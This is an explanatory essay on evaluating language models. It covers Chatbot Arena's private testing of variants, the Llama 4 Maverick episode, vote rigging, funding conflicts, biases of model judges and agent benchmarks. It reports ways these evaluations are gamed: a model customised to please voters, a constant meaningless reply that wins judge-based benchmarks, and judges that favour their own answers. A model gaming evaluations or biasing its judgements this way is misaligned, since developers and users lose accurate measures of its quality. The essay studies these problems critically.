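Huang, Wang and colleagues write that because companies build assistants to serve people, "the ultimate test is whether users prefer them". *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, from NLP News, similarly says that usefulness is "in the eye of the user", but warns that users can be fooled. Benchmarks also reflect the preferences of their designers, which users don't vote on.

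The critics are right about questions like the one on umbrella tax, but persuasion can't fully explain how people vote. In the RSI Arena experiment, the ten models' progress on benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their human ratings, close to the 0.72 between compar:IA's raw ranking and the Epoch index. Voters tend to prefer more capable models, but their votes are a poor guide to some skills, since the model with the best score on the AIME mathematics contest ranked eighth of ten with voters.

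If users' preferences are the standard, as the defenders hold, it also matters when we ask for them. The shopkeeper may vote for a confident answer about tax today and regret it when the tax office writes to him. Arena records only the first judgement. The two will rarely differ for a window notice, and he can click through a website's menus before he votes. But on tax, law or medicine, he votes before he has any way of knowing whether the answer is right.

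Readers can correct for some of this. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose which kinds of prompt matter to them and re-ranks the models to match. An accountant could exclude poems and greetings, but she would still be relying on votes from people who asked about tax because they didn't know the answer, and who might therefore miss a mistake.

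## How private testing and unequal access to data distort the ranking

An Arena rating describes the version of a model that answered the voters' prompts, which may not be the version that people can use. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena (quoted in Willison, 2025). The score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

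The Maverick that anyone could download was a different version. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 battles of the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

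Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". But Meta did not mention that the score didn't apply to the model it was giving away. In a statement Willison reproduces, LMArena promised to update its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. By April 2026, a company that launched a model early on the site had to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can retest it.

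This rule deals with companies that enter one model and release another, but it doesn't stop a company from entering many versions in secret and releasing the one that voters like best.

### Twenty-seven private variants

A few weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's policies favoured a handful of large companies. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and others came from universities and a non-profit laboratory. They combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard statistics, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

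Arena's published data leave out battles with unreleased models. To find these, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site, or 43 including the separate ranking for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main site. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. The period ended just before the Llama 4 release, so Meta was probably testing more than usual.

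A company saw the results of its private tests and could withdraw any variant without publishing the score. Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. They write that Cohere learned of it only in late 2024, after asking why one of its models appeared in so few battles.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects this description. It says that the company published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories had more models to test. It adds that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

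The two accounts are compatible, because a rule can be open to everyone and still mostly help the companies that know about it and have dozens of variants to enter. Private testing was common. By late April 2025, Arena had run over 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 tests of public models.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a company enters ten variants that are equally good, and the standard error of each rating is 10 points. Chance will put some ratings above the true value and others below it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average:

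expected excess = 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

The multiplier depends on the number of variants.

| Equally good variants | Multiplier | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model, since Arena lists models with as few as 1,000 votes and reaching that error takes about 1,200 battles against evenly matched opponents. An extra 15 points from luck would raise a model's expected score against an equal rival only from 50% to 52%, but it could move the model up several places in the text ranking. In November 2026, just 26 points separated the first and tenth models there.

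The excess disappears if Arena rates the winner only on new votes, because a variant that was lucky in its first 1,200 battles is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next 1,200. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the excess is proportional to the old votes' share of the total. It falls from 15 points to about 8 after 1,200 new votes, and to 1.5 after 10,800.

Real variants are rarely equally good, so testing many of them also finds a better model. Suppose the true ratings of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, so the best one should score 1.54 × 22.4 = 34.4 points above the average variant. The real share of this lead is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%, so the chosen variant is truly 27.5 points better than the average one. The other 6.9 points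 are error that new votes would remove.

LMArena defends private testing on the grounds that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. However, the 27.5 points measure only how much Arena's voters prefer the variant, and the version of Llama 4 made for those voters was very different from the one Meta released. A company that enters a single variant gains none of the 34.4 points, so it can rank below a company whose models are slightly worse on average, as happened in a simulation by Singh and colleagues.

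### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These can't both be right for the same family of models, because adding variants never lowers the expected maximum. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. In Arena's own simulation, which used real battles and identical models, the best score after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each was about 11 points too high.

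This fits the table above if the standard error is about 5 points, which is reasonable for 3,000 votes. With Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the excess should be √3 times as large, or about 19 points. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces in a typical test, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena's 11 points measure luck alone, while the larger figures also include the benefit of having more models to choose from.

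Cohere also tried private testing on the real site. It entered two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error, about 21 points either way, overlap. A 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable, but it also supports Singh and colleagues' argument, because a company could publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

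Luck also affects rankings even when no one tests privately. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that among models of equal ability, those near the top of any leaderboard tend to have scores that are too high, and those near the bottom scores that are too low. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the cause is sampling error. The paper proposes correcting the scores for this and grouping models into tiers when their order is uncertain. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) instead suggests requiring each team to submit one final model before it sees any of the tasks. That would prevent companies from choosing among scores, though the winner of a close contest would probably still have been lucky.

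### Who receives the prompts

Arena also gives companies data. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every prompt that voters send to it. Based on each company's share of battles, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. The researchers call another 41 models fully open-source, meaning that their developers released more than the finished model, and these received 8.9%.

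LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of its battles, and that the paper undercounted them by leaving out models such as Llama. But the paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. Closed models received most of the data by either count.

The shares were unequal partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day in the researchers' sample. The highest figure was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the small company Reka. These are maximums, so they exaggerate the usual differences. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because users enjoy the site more that way. This policy is sensible for a chat site, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

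Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had dropped 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, compared with 80% of closed models.

Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired early keeps a rating based on the old mix, and its results against other models reflect that mix too. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. One model beats another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. When the researchers retired one of the four before the second kind became common, the final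 order changed. They chose the win rates, so the example shows that retirement can change a ranking but not how much it has changed Arena's.

### Training on Arena's data

Having last month's prompts can help with this month's battles because people ask similar things. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% had at least a very close match. This is a mild form of contamination, although the repeated prompts come without correct answers to memorise.

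To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They varied the share of training examples that came from Arena battles and took the rest from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o judged the answers instead of people.

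| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely quoted 112% gain is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The absolute increase is 26.4 percentage points, which brings the model level with Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data can make a model much better at Arena-like prompts, at least as judged by another model. LMArena objects that the experiment can't establish anything about Arena itself with certainty, because no person voted. ArenaHard's ranking agrees closely with Arena's, but a model trained for one may not gain as much on the other. The researchers didn't observe any company training on the data this way, though they think it likely.

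It is also unclear whether the improvement was specific to Arena. The comparison data contained a different mix of material, so the same number of real conversations from another chat site might have helped just as much. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. But a model could become much better at writing letters or explaining code without improving on an exam like MMLU. A test on prompts from people who don't use Arena would have answered the question more directly.

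### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. They also wanted it to retire open and closed models at equal rates, list every retired model, and choose battles to reduce uncertainty instead of favouring the closed models of large companies.

Arena adopted some of this. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 2025. The next month, according to its changelog, Arena improved the weighting that offsets unequal exposure, though this doesn't change who receives the prompts.

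Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model privately before release. The label stays until the model has received enough votes after its release. LMArena had first proposed the label only for cases where a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes came in. The adopted rule is broader but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. It targets the right problem, since new votes remove the luck from a selected score.

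Arena has not adopted the two most important recommendations. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a company test several private variants, with no fixed limit. Arena shares the results only with that company, which can withdraw a variant at any time. By contrast, once Arena starts testing a public model, no one can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Companies that test unreleased models still receive conversation data to help improve them.

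Arena has also become vaguer about how much data it will release. In 2025, it promised to publish all the votes behind the ranking from that July, with the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policies, it promises only "a fraction" of the data. Readers still can't look up how many private variants the developer of a first-place model tried.

### Rigged votes

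Dishonest voters could also distort the ranking. Using about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), lifting a model from 129th to 79th place on a simulated leaderboard took about 1,200 votes. Both results come from simulations, so they show that the ranking is vulnerable but not that anyone has rigged it.

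In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Each could raise some models by at least 15 places. The live text ranking has about 90 times as many votes, so the same number of dishonest votes should usually have less effect there.

Arena already limited the number of votes from each network address and screened for bots. In July 2025, it strengthened its filter for conversations in which users try to find out which model is answering. That filter removes less than 4% of votes. In September, Arena added the filter for unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began to apply its filters more consistently across all votes. The January change barely affected the rankings, perhaps because there was little rigging to remove or because the filters missed most of it.

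### Who pays for the ranking

Arena's customers now include the companies it ranks. Arena raised $100 million in seed funding in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September, it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers" that reports how people respond to their models.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. The rate had been $30 million at the January funding round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

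Arena's pricing worsens its conflict of interest. Customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, according to the research firm Sacra, so Arena earns more when laboratories test more. A strict limit on private variants could therefore reduce its revenue if the limit also applied to paid tests. Customers make no long-term spending commitment, so a laboratory unhappy with its ranking could take its business elsewhere. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies whose debt they rate also pay them.

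TechCrunch (2026) asked Arena's founders on a podcast how they could stay neutral when the companies they rank also back them. The investors named in the funding announcements are mostly venture funds, not the leading model developers, so Arena depends on the companies it ranks mainly as customers. But the venture funds may also own shares in some of those companies.

Arena argues that AI needs a neutral third party to test how models behave in real use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The public can use the site and see the rankings for free, so someone else has to pay for the models' answers. Arena has also published its ranking program, and companies can't pay to avoid a bad score for a public model once testing has begun. Its business also depends on its reputation, since laboratories have little reason to pay for evaluations nobody believes.

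These safeguards protect against the crudest form of favouritism, changing a customer's score. Singh and colleagues objected to something else: who gets to test, how often, and which results stay private. They did not accuse Arena of changing scores, and their data end before the paid service began. Outsiders can use the published program to check how Arena turns votes into ratings, but they can't use it to find out about variants that a company tested and withdrew.

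## Using language models as judges

A developer can't easily use Arena to find out whether this week's version of a model writes better than last week's, because collecting enough votes takes days and costs a lot. A fixed test gives a result in minutes, but only on questions whose answers a program can check. Many developers therefore use a model judge, which is a language model or reward model that scores or compares answers in place of a person.

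One common procedure is single-answer grading, in which the judge reads one answer and scores it, for example out of ten. Each new model needs scoring only once, but the scores may shift if the tester changes the judge. Another is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This detects small differences better, but the number of comparisons grows quickly if every model is compared with every other, so testers often compare each model with one fixed baseline.

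The third procedure uses a reward model, which developers train on people's votes to give each answer a numerical score instead of writing text. Suppose it scores two versions of the shopkeeper's window notice at 1.2 and 0.7. The usual formula converts the difference of 0.5 into a predicted 62% chance that a voter would prefer the first, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62.

### MT-Bench and agreement with people

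Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers out of ten, and the tested model's score is the average.

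MT-Bench showed differences between models that MMLU mostly did not. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, scored 52.1% on MMLU against LLaMA-13B's 47.0%, but 6.39 on MT-Bench against 2.61. However, a smaller LLaMA model's MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 after training on only about 3,000 conversations, while its MMLU score rose by two points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a little data can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

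The paper's opening example also shows a weakness in GPT-4's judging. When asked how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, Vicuna answered that mortgage rates may go up. GPT-4 called the answer accurate, although such purchases normally push rates down.

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers from six models. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first of the two questions:

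| Judges | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

The 85% agreement rate leaves out cases where GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, which were more than a third of the total. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, though slightly less often on the follow-up questions (66% against 67%).

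A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. Suppose each person independently picks the majority's favourite of two answers 89.4% of the time. Two people then agree 0.894² + 0.106² = 81% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with each of them 89.4% of the time. GPT-4's choices may simply have been less idiosyncratic than those of individual people.

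Many of the comparisons were also easy, since the six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Agreement was close to 100% for the most unequal pairs and about 70% for the closest ones.

When human voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have covered points they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

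### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of the answers affects the verdict by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. It chose whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in only 5%. An unbiased judge might also give inconsistent verdicts on such similar answers, but it would not favour one position so heavily. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time, partly because it favoured the label "Assistant A".

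Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and counting a win only if the verdicts match, deals with most of the judge's position bias but takes twice as many judgements. In a large test, choosing the order at random can be enough. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency between the two orders to 77.5%, but the researchers who tested this warn that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

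To test whether judges favor longer answers, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Length still affected GPT-4's judgments, despite its relative success on this crude test. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability the judge gives that its answer is better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered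 the rate to 22.9%.

They corrected for length by fitting this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ)

As in Arena's style control, σ turns a number into a probability. The θs are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers in standard deviations, and φ is the effect of length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Because tanh levels off, making a very long answer longer gains little. Setting d to zero and averaging over all the instructions gives the win rate the model would be expected to have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

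After this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% with the same instructions. Claude 2.1's still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. The correction may have been too weak for Claude 2.1, or the model's detailed answers may really have been better.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting off answers on which its model does badly. The formula might then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on φ, so that the program attributes bad results to the model's weakness first.

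Correcting for answer length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not yet correct for style, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4's judgments favored long answers even more than voters' did.

Presentation still affects model judges' verdicts. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases when they recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed the length. GPT-4o is an old model, and some verdicts would probably have changed on a second try even without the rewrites. But *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance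 on auditing model judges still lists length, order and formatting among their biases.

### How Arena-Hard chose its prompts

MT-Bench had too few questions to separate similar models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a larger test built from Arena prompts. Singh and colleagues used it to measure the benefit of training on Arena data.

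Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts. A program sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world relevance. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five. They picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

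The judge compares each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. For each comparison, the judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. Each pair of answers is judged in both orders, giving 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgements produces the ranking.

Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on 20 models that were leading in April 2024. A benchmark separates two models if the 95% confidence intervals for their scores don't overlap.

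| Benchmark | Pairs of models it separates | Rank correlation with Arena | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% | 0.93 | $20 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 83.2% | 0.92 | $10 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 0.90 | $10 |

MT-Bench ranked the models nearly as well as the others did, but its margins of error were too wide to show which differences were real. Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs of models than Arena, which separated 85.8%. However, Arena-Hard's intervals account only for random variation in which judgements were sampled. If the judge consistently rates something more highly than people do, adding prompts will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

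The choice of prompts clearly affected how closely the test matched Arena's rankings. When the researchers applied Arena-Hard's method of selecting prompts to WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the resulting test had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, compared with 0.46 for 250 random prompts from the same collection. The method favours topics such as game development and mathematical proofs over topics such as flirty text messages, so someone who mainly wants help with such messages learns little from Arena-Hard.

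### Mistakes the judge can't see

Judging is also harder when the prompts are hard. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When told to solve the problem before judging, it failed in 6 trials, but it often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3.

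*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively right and the other wrong. GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions picked the right answer only 56.6% of the time overall, and 51% to 75% depending on the category. Newer models are far better at such questions, but they also write answers whose mistakes are harder to find. A judge that matches people's preferences well can therefore still be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, just as a human voter can who doesn't know the answer.

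### Preference for the judge's own answers

A model that judges its own answers may favour them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers left open whether models are biased towards their own answers.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, from 2024, offers a possible explanation for why language models favour their own text when used as judges. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from text by other models and people. The researchers then fine-tuned models to change this ability, and found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text.

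Judges may also prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Earlier studies could hardly rule this out, since they mostly used subjective tasks (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*). *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) compares the judge's marks for its own answers with "gold judgments", a stand-in for the answers' real quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Stronger models often favoured their own answers more, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

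*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* raises the possibility that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it would miss the error no matter who wrote the answer. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, but also picks another model's wrong answer 55% of the time. Authorship can then explain only five percentage points of the preference. After the researchers made this kind of comparison, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant, which still leaves many cases that the judge's ignorance does not explain.

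*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) found that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those same responses. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answer in 40% of its battles, a judge with that bias would choose its own answer in 68%. Comparing judges with people accounts for the possibility that a judge's answers are better, but only as far as people can tell. People miss errors too, so some of the extra preference could still be justified.

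The simplest precaution is not to use a model to judge itself, but Google's guidance warns that judges may also give higher scores to related models. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make the judge's own text harder for it to recognise. Others use several judges, as in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Arena*, had 66 models judge one another and reached a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements. A panel can average out each member's preference for itself, but not a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers.

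### AutoEval

Arena itself began using a model judge in July 2026 with AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted. It uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. For each new model, AutoEval works in four steps:

1. It takes a sample of real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one of the two in each battle.
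3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a soft vote, such as 62% to 38%.
4. Arena's usual program combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates the new model's score.

The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it as human votes come in.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later, since a judge could otherwise do well by memorizing which models usually win. The rank correlation between its scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval ordered over 90% of pairs correctly when the true gap was more than 10 points, and all of them when it was more than 15.

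This is an impressive result, since a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of battles, but it doesn't settle the order of the top models. If the ten best text models of November 2026 were evenly spaced across the 26 points that separated them, 24 of their 45 pairs would be less than 10 points apart. Arena acknowledges that live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other either. The company sensibly suggests using AutoEval to choose promising candidates for a full vote.

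Using a language model as a judge could also make private testing easier, since a laboratory that can score a version of its model in an hour could try hundreds of them. New human votes would correct the inflated score of the version it chose, but the laboratory might already have rejected one that people would have liked better.

### What a correlation of 0.98 can hide

Designers of model judges usually measure their success by the rank correlation with Arena. For n models without ties, this is

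ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a judge ranks 40 models and gets the bottom 32 exactly right but puts the top eight in reverse order. The squared differences add up to 168, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 168 / (40 × 1,599) = 0.984

This judge would mislead someone choosing among the best eight models, even though its correlation is above 0.98. Most of that correlation comes from telling strong models from weak ones, which is easy.

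AlpacaEval's results fit this pattern. Its corrected version had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking over 38 models, but only 0.92 over the 20 leading models in Li and colleagues' comparison. The two comparisons did not use exactly the same Arena ranking, so the range of models may not explain the whole drop. Arena's figures for pairs of models at different distances from each other are more useful, and they rule out a failure as bad as the example's unless the top eight models are very close together.

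A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models. If one benchmark predicts that model A will beat model B 60% of the time and another predicts 90%, both rank A above B. Li and colleagues therefore also score the predicted probabilities, which penalises a benchmark most when it gives a high probability to the wrong result.

A test's scores may match human preferences among existing models but still be unreliable for a model whose developer sets out to fool the judge. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench had tracked human preferences well among models that tried to answer the question. But in 2024, researchers found that giving the same meaningless reply to every question could achieve winning scores on all three, although no voter would have preferred that reply to a real answer.

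### Judges that learn from voters

Even a perfect correlation with Arena would only mean that the judge reproduced the voters' ranking. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" because its voters probably have biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, however, treats the votes as ground truth when calculating correlations.

Suppose the shopkeeper's tax question gets one wrong but confident answer and one correct but plain one, and 60% of voters pick the wrong one. A reward model trained to predict votes is most accurate when it gives the wrong answer a 60% chance of winning. If it gave 20% because it had learned the tax rules, further training would move its prediction back towards 60%. Training on more votes would help it predict more accurately how often voters pick the wrong answer.

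Arena reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models acting as judges. This makes it better for estimating an Arena score, but not necessarily better at recognising good answers, because a judge that catches an error most voters miss scores lower on this measure. Style control and the factuality ranking can correct some of the voters' biases afterwards, but only those that someone has measured.

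Voters' tastes also change, so a reward model goes out of date. Arena has to train on old votes to have enough data and on recent ones to reflect what people now expect. As models improve, the reward model has to detect smaller differences between them.

A judge can sometimes examine more than a voter would. In November 2026, Arena described judges that operate an application as a user would, instead of only reading its code or looking at a screenshot. Training a model with rewards from such a judge raised its Arena score by 50 points, enough to win 57% of battles against the earlier version. The judge had presumably found faults that also bothered voters, such as buttons that did nothing. Voters often can't see the faults in answers to tax questions, so training with a judge could improve those answers just as much without gaining any votes.

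## Evaluating agents on open-ended work

An agent preparing the shopkeeper's April report may open a dozen files, write a short program to add up the sales, notice that a week is missing, and look for it elsewhere. Many different reports would be acceptable, as with the window notice. A program can check the totals, but someone has to decide whether the report is good enough to use.

Long jobs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If a job has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 50 right about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 98% per step, this falls to about 36%. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so a long job also tests their ability to recover from errors, which a single question hardly tests.

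Such tests are expensive. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is a set of 82 hard tasks chosen from many agent benchmarks, and the runs used to choose them took 226 billion tokens and cost over $300,000 in computing. The leading agent completed 21 tasks (25.6%). With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way.

### The harness

A language model can't open a file by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory during a test. The harness may also control what is kept when the record of a long job no longer fits into the model's input. An agent's benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

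ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows how much the setup used to run a model can affect its score. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. At launch, people could solve all the environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

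Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost nine points lower under the same conditions, but reached 100% with an adapted setup. Comparing each model's best published score would therefore put Astra 21 points ahead. The standard setup is better for comparing models, as long as it doesn't happen to suit one of them, though a buyer who can use the adapted setup may care more about the 100%.

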